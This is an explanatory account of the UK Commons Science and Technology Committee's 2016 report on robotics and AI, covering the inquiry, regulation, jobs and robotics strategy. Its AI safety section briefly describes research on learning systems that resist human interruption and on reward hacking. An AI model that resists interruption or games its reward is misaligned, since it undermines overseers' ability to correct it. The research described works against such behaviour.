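# The UK Commons Science and Technology Committee's 2016 report "Robotics and artificial intelligence"

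## What was the inquiry, and why did MPs hold it?

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) was one of the first reports on artificial intelligence (AI) from any parliament. The committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, published it on 12 October 2016 after an inquiry of just under seven months. The MPs judged it too early to regulate AI across all sectors. They asked for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science. They also criticised the government for having no published plan for digital skills and no strategy for robotics. The government replied on 16 January 2017.

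### What a select committee can and cannot do

A select committee is a group of MPs who examine a government department or a subject. Each department has one, with up to 11 members, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. The members choose what to look into, invite written evidence, question witnesses and publish what they find. The Science and Technology Committee was slightly unusual because its formal task was to examine the Government Office for Science, a small office that advises ministers, but in practice it followed science and technology across government. In the same parliamentary session it also reported on satellites, digital skills and smart energy meters.

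A select committee can make recommendations to the government but cannot order it to follow them. The government replies in writing, and has undertaken to do so within two months where possible. It sometimes publishes the reply itself as a Command Paper. Otherwise it sends the committee a memorandum, which the committee can print as a "special report", with or without its own comments. The committee can take more evidence if the reply does not satisfy it.

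Even the two-month limit for replies is only a convention. In June 2026 a committee chair complained in the Commons that a reply from the Department of Health and Social Care was two months overdue. According to Westminster Brief's *Point of Order*, the Deputy Speaker called the deadline a "long-standing and well-understood convention". The reply to the AI report was also late, by about five weeks. It appeared as the Fifth Special Report of Session 2016–17 (HC 896), which Parliament's catalogue now lists as *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017), under the committee's present name, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

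### The statement nobody could write

The inquiry grew out of what the committee called an "evidence check", which it was running around the turn of 2016. The committee asked the government for short statements of the evidence behind a number of policies, then put them online for experts and the public to critique by 29 January 2016. Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, said in Utility Week's *Public invited to scrutinise smart meter policy* that the checks should show how the government uses evidence to make policy.

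The committee had asked for statements on nine policy areas, and it later complained of "regrettable" delays in a press release reproduced in WiredGov's *Government not clear on smart meter benefits* (2016). Ministers sent no statement for two of the areas because nobody could identify a department in charge. The release does not name those two areas, but AI was very probably one of them. In the AI report, the MPs said they acted because they had asked for a brief account of the evidence behind the government's AI policy and the government could not supply one.

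If AI was one of the two, the evidence was thin and no part of the government had clear responsibility for the subject. That would help explain why the MPs complained so often in their report about a lack of leadership.

Another, more public reason for the inquiry was AlphaGo's success at the board game Go. On 15 March 2016 the program, from the London company Google DeepMind, finished a 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. The inquiry opened a week later, on 22 March, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. Blackwood's launch statement, carried in Tech City News' *UK government launches AI and robotics inquiry* (2016), began, "Robots are now beating humans at even the most complex games, like Go." Blackwood also cited a forecast that the global AI market would reach $2–6 trillion by 2025. In April, Donnelly (2016) wrote to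 Blackwood for the machine learning working group of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, and attributed the recent attention to AI partly to AlphaGo's success.

The MPs also argued that policymakers tend to understand a new technology too late to influence it. They hoped their inquiry would come early enough to be useful. That spring, the government had announced a transport bill meant to encourage driverless cars, and the White House had started a series of workshops on the implications of AI. The MPs took both as signs that the timing was right.

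### Questions, submissions and witnesses

The committee asked for written evidence by 29 April on four points:

- what robotics and AI would mean for jobs, and how the government was preparing for the change in skills;
- how far the UK was exploiting the social and economic opportunities;
- whether research funding would keep the country at the forefront;
- what social, legal and ethical issues the technologies raised, and how to address them.

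Only the last of these concerns ethics or law, yet half of the report's eight conclusions ended up there.

The committee received 67 written submissions. Contributors included Google DeepMind, the Royal Society, manufacturers such as BAE Systems and ABB, university departments, campaigners against autonomous weapons and private individuals. Four organisations concerned with catastrophic risks and the long-term future, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sent a joint paper. The committee then put 159 questions to 12 witnesses over two afternoons.

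| Hearing | Witness | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May, first panel | Rob Buckingham | Director of RACE, a robotics centre of the UK Atomic Energy Authority |
| | Stephen Muggleton | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence |
| | Nick Jennings | Royal Society working group on machine learning |
| | Philip Nelson | Chair of Research Councils UK, which represented the public research funders |
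| 24 May, second panel | Richard Moyes | Managing partner of Article 36, a group concerned about autonomous weapons |
| | Owen Cotton-Barratt | Research fellow, Future of Humanity Institute |
| 28 June, first panel | Rose Luckin | Professor at University College London, working on AI in education |
| | Angus Knowles-Cutler | Vice chairman of Deloitte, the professional services firm |
| | Michael Osborne | Associate professor of machine learning, University of Oxford |
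| | Paul Mason | Director at Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency |
| 28 June, second panel | Dave Coplin | "Chief Envisioning Officer", Microsoft |
| | Mike Wilson | Sales manager, ABB Robotics |

No minister appears in the list. Nelson, Mason and Buckingham worked for public bodies, and Jennings had until recently been a chief scientific adviser in government, but none of them could answer for policy. The government gave only written evidence, through the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills and the department that replaced it that July. This left a gap in an inquiry that began with a question the government had failed to answer. On 24 May, the Labour MP Graham Stringer asked what had become of a robotics council that ministers had promised a year earlier, and Buckingham, an engineer, had to explain that "it did not happen".

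DeepMind gave no oral evidence either. Instead, three members, Blackwood, Victoria Borwick and Matt Warman, visited its offices in King's Cross on 6 June and met two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis. The report describes the visit only in a short annex. The company's staff explained how AlphaGo had trained for the match and how it had played moves that commentators at first took for mistakes. They showed a video of a program that had learned from experience to play old Atari video games better than people could. They also described a hospital app for spotting patients with acute kidney injury, which, according to the annex, used no AI. The discussion of safety covered "safe exploration", the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error while keeping it within set limits.

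### From draft to reply

Blackwood's time as chair ended on 19 July, before the committee had agreed the report's text. Stephen Metcalfe, who later became chair, told MPs in a debate that Blackwood had been "promoted to Government" (Parallel Parliament, 2017). Tania Mathias, the Conservative MP for Twickenham, became interim chair and brought the draft to the committee on 13 September.

Five of the ten remaining members attended that meeting, four Conservatives and one from the Scottish National Party. None of the committee's four Labour members attended. The five agreed paragraphs 1 to 99, the annex and the summary, and the minutes record no amendments or votes. The report came out a month later. By the time the government responded in January, Metcalfe was chair, the inquiry's third in ten months. The inquiry formally closed on 3 May 2017, when Parliament dissolved for a general election.

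### AI as the MPs saw it in 2016

The MPs used AlphaGo to show both how far AI had come and how limited it still was. Go has a larger board than chess and, on average, more possible moves per turn, and researchers had widely regarded it as an unsolved "grand challenge". But AlphaGo could only play Go, as DeepMind had told the committee. The MPs described what such systems could do as "specialised tricks", a phrase from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. A system built for one task or area is usually called narrow AI. Nobody had built general AI, which would match the breadth of human intelligence.

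The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee credited the recent progress to faster processors, a profusion of data and newer techniques such as deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of simple computing units. Much of this progress was in machine learning. Instead of writing the rule a machine is to follow, programmers give an algorithm a large set of examples, and it finds a statistical rule that connects the inputs with the correct outputs. Spam filters and voice recognition on phones work this way. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 28 June, Osborne attributed most of the progress to data. He said the field had advanced less through new algorithms than by finding narrow tasks for existing ones. Translation had once looked too complex to automate, but this changed when researchers could collect enormous quantities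 of text that people had already translated.

The MPs acknowledged that there was no agreed definition of AI, and took a working definition from a submission by Transpolitica, a group with links to the Transhumanist Party UK. (Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities.) The submission, *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (Karran, 2016), loosely defines AI as "a set of statistical tools and algorithms" that help to form intelligent software specialising in a single area or task. Under this definition, the software lets computers simulate elements of human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification.

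This definition has obvious weaknesses. It explains artificial intelligence partly in terms of "intelligent software", and it excludes general AI, since a program that handled many unrelated tasks would not fit. Karran excluded general AI on purpose, choosing to cover only the narrow applications then coming into mainstream use, and the MPs likewise offered the definition for AI "as it currently stands". That was probably good enough for a report that proposed no law, though a statute would have needed a tighter definition. When the committee began a later inquiry into AI, it turned to Osborne again and first asked him how he would define artificial intelligence, according to a transcript from UK Parliament.

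Robotics needed its own description because most robots in 2016 used no AI, and some AI programs, such as AlphaGo, were not robots. Blackwood's launch statement had suggested that AlphaGo was one. The MPs adopted Innovate UK's description of robots as machines that carry out a series of actions on behalf of humans. They considered robotics and AI together because they expected more and more robots to run on machine learning.

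Several witnesses were confident that general AI was remote. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May, Stringer, an MP, asked "the 'Terminator' question", whether machines could get out of control, as in the film. Jennings replied that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime". Buckingham and Muggleton agreed that it was a very long way off, and a month later Luckin and Osborne also placed general AI far in the future. Nelson was more guarded, saying only that the future is hard to predict.

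In the report, the MPs were less confident than the witnesses. They wrote that people still disagreed about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all, and they quoted a warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists that dismissing the idea could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". They made no forecast, and none of their eight conclusions mentions general AI by name. In a press release on publication day, carried in WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), Mathias said AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*. Ten years later, a single general-purpose model can translate, hold a conversation, write software and prove new theorems, so the leading systems are no longer the one-task machines of the 2016 definition.

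### A guide to the report

After an introduction, the report has three main chapters. Chapter 2 deals with productivity, jobs and education. Chapter 3 covers ethical and legal questions, including bias, privacy, liability and how to check that a system works as intended. Chapter 4 is about research and funding, and almost entirely about robotics and autonomous systems, the government's label for robots and for machines that can sense, decide and act with some independence. The eight numbered conclusions and recommendations follow the same order:

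1. Education and training must become flexible enough for lifelong re-skilling, and government leadership on this has been lacking.
2. The government must publish its Digital Strategy without delay.
3. It is too soon for sector-wide regulation of AI, but careful scrutiny should begin now.
4. The main ethical issues need continuous monitoring, and the UK is well placed to lead the thinking on them.
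5. A standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence should examine the social, ethical and legal implications of AI.
6. Its members should come from law, social science, philosophy, industry, campaign groups and the public as well as from science and engineering.
7. The government has no strategy for robotics and has not set up the leadership council it promised.
8. It should create that council, which should help to produce a national strategy that includes a robotics institute.

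## What risks did the report identify, and why did it want a commission instead of regulation?

The report's ethics chapter begins with the technical problem of how to check a machine that keeps learning. It then covers unexplained decisions, bias, patient data, liability and weapons, before turning to the question of who should make the rules.

### Checking machines that keep learning

Verification and validation means checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. Jennings told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that this was now largely possible for ordinary software, for anyone willing to pay for it. Engineers can prove that a program will do certain things and will not do others, but the proof covers only the program they examined. If the system keeps learning after its release, its behaviour can drift from what they proved. At the committee's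 hearing on 24 May, Jennings said that scientists had no general method for checking systems that adapt, and that the problem needed basic research.

Innovate UK and the roboticist David Lane wrote much the same. Osborne thought researchers were partly to blame because they had prioritised slightly better results on tasks such as classifying images over understanding the resulting algorithms. Muggleton wanted a way to find exactly where a learning system had failed, so that engineers could retrain it.

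### Decisions without reasons

As an example of an unexplained decision, the MPs cited a move by AlphaGo that commentators took for a malfunction. The program could not explain the move, and no human could fully reconstruct the reasons for it. This does not matter in a board game, but the MPs worried about the same opacity in finance and in medicine, where a patient might want a human to justify a treatment before accepting it.

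Several witnesses asked for transparency, but they meant different things by it. Coplin wanted to see the "pattern or rules" behind an outcome. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory wanted investigators to be able to inspect a system's logic after a disaster. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that people could understand the underlying algorithms and still not know how a system reached its decisions, which makes Coplin's demand harder to meet than it sounds. He also distinguished between transparency to programmers, to users and to the public, and between coarse and fine-grained understanding. Blackwood suggested that most people would never follow the algorithms but might trust a separate process that checked the machine for them. The report recorded support for "meaningful transparency" but included none of these distinctions.

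They also pointed to a legal remedy, writing that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to take effect in 2018, would create a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. That claim was too confident. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi noted in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that the regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which is not binding. The binding articles promise "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the three took to mean a general account of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information has to be meaningful to the person affected, and that this amounts to a right to explanation.

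In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice took a position closer to the second view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The MPs' phrase is therefore now roughly right for the EU, though the provision covers only certain fully automated decisions with serious effects. The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since amended the rules on automated decisions, but the 2025 judgment does not bind British courts.

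### Biased data and private data

In 2015 Google's photo app labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. The MPs used the case to explain how a system can discriminate without anyone intending it. The app learned from example photographs, and a system trained mostly on white faces will be worse at recognising others. Ansgar Koene and Yohko Hatada of the University of Nottingham told the committee that every data-driven system is susceptible to this problem, because the choice of training data tends to reflect unconscious cultural biases. The MPs could not tell how much attention developers were paying to it. They pointed again to the GDPR, which contained safeguards against discriminatory profiling, but did not propose a test for bias or a duty to look for it.

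Privacy was already a matter of public controversy. That spring, newspapers had reported that DeepMind was working with National Health Service hospitals, and had questioned how much patient data the company could see, whether patients had consented and who owned the data. The case was an awkward example for a report on AI because DeepMind's kidney app didn't use any. Cotton-Barratt gave a better reason to think AI changes the problem, arguing that it can extract more from limited data, so people have less privacy even if they share no more than before. When Warman asked whether patients should worry less if only a machine saw their records, Cotton-Barratt said perhaps, provided the machine never passed the confidential details on to a human.

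The MPs' remedy here was a Council of Data Ethics to weigh privacy against public benefit. They had recommended it in an earlier report on big data, and the government had already agreed to set it up within the Alan Turing Institute.

### Cars, weapons and who answers for them

If a driverless car causes one kind of harm to avoid another, the manufacturer, the software developer or the owner might be responsible. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told the MPs that judges could decide this case by case, but only after someone had been hurt, and at great expense. In July 2016 the government proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover product liability, so that motorists who had handed over full control to the car would still be covered. Insurers could then argue in court about who should pay. The consultation closed on 9 September, four days before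 the committee agreed its report, and the MPs described the plan without judging it.

The committee was just as reticent about lethal autonomous weapons, which can assess a situation and decide what to do without human control. The government said existing humanitarian law was enough and British weapons would always be under human control. Moyes replied that "human control" needed a definition, and gave three cases. If a commander picks one object and the weapon strikes it, a human is plainly in control. If the commander names a type of object within a certain area, control is looser. If the weapon has a broad list of target types and operates over a wide area for a long time, the commander cannot predict where it will strike.

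This was also Moyes's argument against relying on existing law, which requires commanders to judge whether each "attack" is proportionate. As weapons operate over larger areas and for longer periods, a single attack can become too broad for any commander to know enough to make that judgment. Moyes did not oppose all automation. For example, he had no moral objection to a weapon that switched itself off when it detected a red cross on a nearby vehicle.

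The MPs quoted Moyes on keeping a human "in the loop" but left out the argument about the size of an attack, which was the most direct reply to the government's position. Article 36 had asked in *Ensuring meaningful human control* for a broad review, so that defence interests alone would not drive British policy. The MPs did not take up the request, and their conclusions do not mention weapons.

### What the MPs took from AI safety research

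The report cites two pieces of research from June 2016 as signs of progress on verification. The first is a "kill switch" that DeepMind was working on with Oxford academics. A system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid human interruption if being interrupted lowers its reward. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute proposed a way to stop interruptions from influencing what the system learns, so that it has no reason to resist them. The second is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which sets out five practical problems, including "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. The MPs gave the paper one sentence, which names none of the five problems. One of them, safe exploration, is mentioned only in the annex on the MPs' visit to DeepMind.

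The report also left out much else that Cotton-Barratt told the committee. When Blackwood asked how close general-purpose machines were, Cotton-Barratt said it was very hard to be confident, but that in several surveys the average AI expert gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of it in the 2020s. He added that the experts might be optimists, but they knew the technology better than outsiders did. The report included neither these figures nor Jennings's answer to the "Terminator" question earlier in the same hearing, which is hard to reconcile with them.

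Cotton-Barratt drew practical advice from this uncertainty:

- Legislators should not try to settle the long-term questions yet, but the rules they made now should still work if systems became radically more capable.
- Researchers should already be studying how to check very powerful systems. For most technologies that would be premature, but the possible effects of this one were extreme enough to justify designing ahead.
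- Making machines act in line with human interests might prove easy or hard. Reasonable people disagreed, and the government should not simply assume it would be easy.

None of this is in the report, but the MPs used other parts of the same testimony for a different purpose. When Cotton-Barratt called the UK "world-leading", he meant in research on the effects of more general and powerful AI, and he named the Oxford and Cambridge centres that did it. The MPs turned this into a claim that the UK leads the world in "considering the implications of AI". They also cited his plea for early attention to general AI, "even if it is still some decades off", to support addressing the legal and ethical issues of current systems.

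The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had warned the committee in April that short-term concerns would always push long-term questions aside unless a standing body dealt with them explicitly. He wanted that body to sit under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. His submission, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in the 1960s that an ultra-intelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the economy as John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the huge impact could be good or bad. The MPs cited the submission in a footnote to support the point that general AI did not yet exist.

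### Too early to regulate?

The witnesses were less divided over regulation than the committee's conclusion might suggest. Innovate UK wanted legal frameworks that settled who was responsible for what, and reported a "genuine request" for them from researchers and industry. Wilson of ABB complained that standards for robots were not keeping up with the technology. But Buckingham warned of "too much red tape around this at the wrong time", and said regulators should act when they had more information about the problems. The trade association techUK called governance frameworks "vital" for discussing the ethics of AI, but also warned that over-regulation could stifle innovation and make the UK lose its lead.

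Nelson compared AI with flying, saying that people trust aircraft because an aviation authority regulates them and investigators examine every accident. He thought something similar would probably be needed. The MPs inserted the words "AI systems" when they quoted this, though Nelson had been using autonomous vehicles as his example. He also wanted regulation phased in to avoid stifling innovation.

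Jennings made the best argument for the MPs' position, but they did not use it. Jennings said the law should regulate uses of AI rather than its underlying principles, because a driverless car and a phone that recognises speech may share the same techniques but carry very different dangers. This is a good reason not to write one set of rules for the whole field, however mature the technology becomes, but it does not justify delaying rules for cars or weapons. The MPs' conclusion that it was "too soon" for sector-wide regulation fits this argument, but they based it on timing, and they recommended no rules for particular uses either.

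The MPs were more troubled that nobody was in charge. DeepMind had an ethics board, the engineers' body IEEE had begun an initiative on autonomous systems, and a European Parliament committee was drafting proposals. The MPs could not tell whether any of these groups were learning from one another. They quoted Geoff Mulgan, chief executive of the innovation foundation Nesta, who said "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

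### Two models for a new body

In a joint submission, the Oxford and Cambridge centres and their partners suggested a "Warnock-style" commission. In 1982 the government had asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry into in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and embryo research. The inquiry reported in 1984 and disbanded, and Parliament later created a permanent regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Jennings also praised this sequence and contrasted it with the handling of genetically modified crops, where the public had not been involved early enough.

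Geoff Mulgan, in *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*, proposed a permanent public institution able to "interrogate, inspect and influence" technology as it developed. He too cited human fertilisation as a success and genetically modified crops as a failure. He argued that public trust depends on such institutions, and that without it the country would lose much of the economic benefit. According to the MPs, the body would have powers like those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing group of experts that ministers had abolished in 2011.

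A Warnock-style inquiry can settle principles and hand them to a regulator, but it then disbands, so it cannot respond as the technology changes. Mulgan's commission would continue, but without a regulator to act on its findings, it would depend on others to do so.

### The commission the MPs asked for

The MPs chose a standing body. Paragraphs 71 to 74 contain the whole design:

| Element | What the MPs recommended |
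|---|---|
| Host | The Alan Turing Institute |
| Remit | To study what current and possible future AI means for society, ethics and the law |
| Main task | To establish principles for developing and applying AI techniques |
| Advice | To tell the government of any regulation needed "on limits to its progression" |
| Members | Experts in law, social science, philosophy, computing, natural science, mathematics and engineering, with people from industry, campaign groups and the public |
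| Public role | A programme of wide-ranging public dialogue |
| Related body | Close coordination with the Council of Data Ethics |

The advice on limits is the boldest part because it implies that some development might have to stop. Very little in the chapter leads up to it. When Blackwood asked on 24 May whether there was any AI that researchers should not be building, Nelson made a general case for standards without giving an example.

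The commission's membership did not include ministers or officials. Coplin had wanted government to be included, and so had the Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of the Oxford Martin School. The institute proposed a standing body that included ministries, alongside separate regulatory bodies in industry and government (Oxford Martin School, 2016). Leaving ministries out may have helped the commission's independence, but it also meant that nobody in government had a duty to listen to it.

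The MPs had evidence that the usual approach to public dialogue was too narrow. For example, a March 2016 workshop on "RAS Policy and the Public" invited policymakers, academics and industry leaders. The committee itself heard from 61 primary school children, whose first priority for robots was to help disabled people "move and walk".

The MPs did not say what powers the commission would have, who would pay for it, who would appoint its members or to whom it would report. They did not give it anything like the inspecting role Mulgan wanted, or propose a regulator like the one that followed Warnock. They also did not explain how its work would differ from that of the Council of Data Ethics in the same institute, which they needed to do if they wanted ministers to pay for a second body. When Warman asked whether AI needed its own ethics council, Cotton-Barratt thought the data council might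 be enough for now, because much of data science used the same algorithms.

### The American and European reports

The White House published its own report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, on the same day as the MPs published theirs. Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*, compared the two with a draft on robotics by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. They found that the White House wanted light regulation that fitted AI into existing schemes, such as those for cars and aircraft. The European committee went furthest towards new law, proposing an EU agency for robotics and AI, a register of smart robots and possibly compulsory insurance, but it left out AI without a physical body, such as AlphaGo.

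Unlike the MPs, the White House also recommended research on longer-term AI and its risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies risks from advanced AI, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

Cath and colleagues, who all had posts at the Alan Turing Institute, the proposed host of the commission, criticised all three reports for not explicitly setting out the part AI should play in a good society. Without such an account, they argued, companies would set the standard by default. They also thought all three reports relied on free-market ideas without acknowledging it, and risked passing responsibility for ethics to companies and citizens. They wrote that AI was not a utility to regulate "only once it is mature", an objection to the MPs' "too soon" argument. They acknowledged that none of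 the three reports may have aimed to provide a grand design. The MPs had left the principles for their commission to work out.

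## What did the report ask for on jobs, skills and robotics, and what followed?

The report's other four conclusions concern the economy. In two of them, the MPs asked for a digital strategy and a leadership council for robotics, both of which the government had already promised.

### How many jobs were at risk?

In 2014 Osborne and an Oxford colleague, Carl Benedikt Frey, working with Deloitte, estimated that 35% of UK jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. A year later Andrew Haldane, chief economist of the Bank of England, put the number at up to 15 million over the same period, nearly half of all UK jobs. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted both figures without commenting on the gap between them, although the two studies used similar methods. Deloitte added that jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times more vulnerable than jobs paying £100,000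 or more, but this figure came from the same work as the 35% estimate and so was not an independent forecast.

The 35% figure counts jobs that machines could technically do. Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that it did not account for social and political resistance, the difficulty of installing the technology, or whether a machine would cost less than a worker. He expected these "brakes" to weaken if labour became scarce or expensive. The figure is therefore not a forecast of unemployment, and employment statistics cannot easily refute it. In 2025 about three-quarters of people aged 16 to 64 in the UK were in work, about the same share as in 2016.

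Knowles-Cutler cited a Deloitte study of 360 types of job, which found that over 15 years technology had destroyed about 800,000 UK jobs and created 3.5 million, with the new jobs paying on average £10,000 more. Osborne did not think this too optimistic, but he worried about what future jobs would pay. He said a lorry driver who lost work to an autonomous vehicle might find only a service job on much lower wages, because the social skills that machines lack are common among people and employers pay little for them. He also said that jobs were safest in London and much less safe in other regions.

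Other witnesses objected to framing the question as humans against machines. Coplin of Microsoft preferred to discuss helping people achieve more than they could alone. Muggleton gave the example of genetics, where a machine can sort through millions of hypotheses and pick out the best ones for scientists, amplifying their work as a telescope amplifies an astronomer's. Knowles-Cutler recalled spending a 12-hour day with microfiches and a hand calculator as a new analyst in 1985. A young colleague had recently done the same work in 40 minutes, yet the consulting industry had grown.

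Osborne replied that a machine can replace a worker without doing every task in the job, a good point that the report did not include. Word processors ended the typing pool even though they could not make coffee or chat with colleagues. Typing was nearly all of a typist's job, whereas consultants still had plenty to do when research became faster. A count of "jobs at risk" does not distinguish between these two cases.

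The MPs' claims about productivity were less well supported. They cited a Barclays estimate that £1.24 billion of investment in automation would add £60.5 billion to the economy over a decade, a return of nearly fifty to one, and did not question it. Stringer had been more sceptical at the June hearing, asking why national productivity was not rising if technology had already done so much. Knowles-Cutler suggested that cheap labour had discouraged firms from installing machines. The MPs left this exchange out of the report and concluded that "we know" gains in productivity are "on the horizon".

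### Training, and a strategy 14 months late

Since nobody could say which jobs would disappear, the MPs asked for education and training flexible enough to let people re-skill throughout their working lives. Luckin said schools concentrated on "the routine cognitive skills that are the easiest to automate", and wanted pupils also to learn negotiation, communication and how to combine information from several sources. She also said that one research council funded technology and another funded education, but neither would fund work that needed both, such as AI tutoring systems.

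The MPs quoted Luckin at length but did not recommend any change to what schools teach or say who should pay for adults to retrain. They did notice that the government was closing the UK Commission for Employment and Skills, a public body that had published scenarios for a more automated labour market in 2014. Ministers announced the closure in July 2016 and did not mention the commission's scenarios in their evidence.

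The MPs' firmest request was for the government to publish its Digital Strategy "without delay". It had been due in January 2016. That March, Ed Vaizey, then the minister responsible, said it was already written, according to Silicon UK's *MPs ‘Disappointed’ At Lack Of Government Digital Strategy*. The Prime Minister, Theresa May, acknowledged the MPs' report in a letter from 10 Downing Street (2016) on 30 November. She said the government was committed to developing high-level digital skills, but did not mention the strategy.

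Metcalfe (2017), in *Letter from Stephen Metcalfe MP to Matt Hancock MP*, complained to the new digital minister on 13 January about the government's reply to the committee's separate report on digital skills. That reply had taken six months, and seven of the 27 recommendations it was meant to answer concerned the missing strategy. The strategy had still not appeared when the government published its reply to the AI report three days later.

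The government finally published its digital strategy on 1 March 2017. The main promise in *Digital Strategy to make Britain the best place in the world* was more than four million free training opportunities. Pledges from three companies add up to about that number: Lloyds Banking Group would train 2.5 million people, charities and small businesses, Barclays would help up to a million people, and BT would reach 500,000 schoolchildren. The Lloyds training included internet banking, which was useful for people who had never been online but would not have prepared a lorry driver or a paralegal for a new occupation.

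In *Digital skills and inclusion*, the skills chapter of the UK government's strategy, ministers accepted that people would need new skills throughout their careers. Their main commitment to adults was free training in basic digital skills, where colleges and other providers offered it. They also promised help for future specialists, including a new college that would train 5,000 students over five years. The strategy offered much less to experienced workers whose jobs might disappear, although the forecasts were about them. The government had published the strategy the MPs asked for, but it provided only part of the lifelong training they had also requested.

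Ministers still rely heavily on companies for training. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was working with 11 large firms to train 7.5 million workers in "essential AI skills" by 2030 (Westminster Brief, *AI workforce training*).

### The robotics council ministers promised and dropped

In 2013 the government named robotics and autonomous systems (RAS) as one of "Eight Great Technologies" in which it expected the UK to lead the world. A group of academics and industrialists, supported by Innovate UK, then wrote a strategy, RAS 2020, published in July 2014. One of its eight recommendations was a Leadership Council of senior people from industry, academia and government. Greg Clark, then minister for universities and science, accepted this recommendation on the government's behalf in March 2015, in *Response to the Robotics and Autonomous Systems Strategy*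 (Clark, 2015). He had told officials to set up the council.

A general election followed in May, and the council was never set up. When the MPs asked why, the business department, by then headed by Clark, replied that "things have moved on since then". It pointed to a meeting of senior officials from across government and to a new robotics lead within the department.

RAS 2020 had no official standing either. Buckingham, who co-wrote it, said the government had neither requested nor paid for it. Some of the industry also disliked it. Wilson's company, ABB, sells industrial robots, most of which repeat a fixed sequence of movements in a controlled setting. Wilson thought academics had steered the strategy towards more advanced, autonomous machines, while British factories had too few ordinary industrial robots. The UK had about 31 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, against about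 160 in Germany.

The MPs used a cruder comparison from Mason of Innovate UK, who said firms had installed 2,400 robots in the UK in 2015 and 75,000 in China. China's manufacturing industry is far larger, so Wilson's figures are better evidence that the UK was behind.

Mason also tried to correct a figure cited since the start of the inquiry. RAS 2020 had quoted an estimate that these technologies would have an impact of $1.9–6.4 trillion a year by 2025, and Blackwood had given similar numbers as the size of the AI market. Mason explained that the trillions were the wider economic impact, and that the market itself would be perhaps $20–50 billion by 2020. The MPs still gave the larger estimate in their report, as an "impact on global markets", without the correction.

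Funding was a more immediate problem. In 2015 the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology had calculated that 80% of the funding for RAS research came from the European Union, which the UK voted to leave in June 2016. One research council had tripled its robotics funding since 2010, to £33.8 million, and Innovate UK had committed another £20–30 million. Mason admitted that Innovate UK's sum looked small for a whole country when ABB alone had spent about €1.15 billion on research and development in 2012, though not all of that went on robots.

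The MPs also reported a shortage of trained people, even though some doctoral centres in robotics received about 100 applications a year for around 10 places.

In their last recommendation, the MPs asked for three things:

- a RAS Leadership Council with members from academia, industry and, "crucially", the government;
- a National RAS Strategy, with the government's backing, that set out its ambitions and financial support;
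- a National RAS Institute or a "Catapult", one of the centres where Innovate UK brings businesses and researchers together to develop products.

Mason had told the MPs that an institute and a Catapult would do different jobs. An institute would pursue the next generation of science and would probably do little to help companies grow. He wanted both, along with a wider funding programme for companies, but there was no money for an institute and the decision was up to ministers. The MPs treated the institute and the Catapult as alternatives and did not say which they preferred.

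### What the government did about robotics

The government made no firm commitment to any of the three in its January 2017 reply, according to Out-Law News' *New UK centre on robotics being considered* (2017). It accepted that "there is more that can be done", and said it would consider the best model of leadership for robotics as it developed its industrial strategy, and review whether the field needed a new centre, stronger existing centres or more grants. It was more definite about money, and cited an extra £2 billion a year for research and development by the end of the parliament and a new Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, with robotics and AI among its possible priorities.

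The money did follow. In February 2017 ministers announced £17.3 million for university research, including robots for nuclear sites and tiny surgical robots, according to the UK government's *£17 million boost for the UK's booming artificial intelligence sector*. A larger programme under the Challenge Fund paid for robots that could work in places too dangerous for people, such as nuclear plants, deep mines and the North Sea. The UK government first promised £93 million over four years. By the time the programme ended in 2022 it had awarded £112 million to more than 200 organisations, according to UKRI's *Robots for a safer world*. (UKRI, or UK Research and Innovation, is the main public research funder.)

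The programme set up four research hubs rather than a single national institute, led from universities in Surrey, Birmingham, Edinburgh and Manchester. One specialised in space, one in offshore energy and two in nuclear work. None was meant for the ordinary factories that Wilson had worried about.

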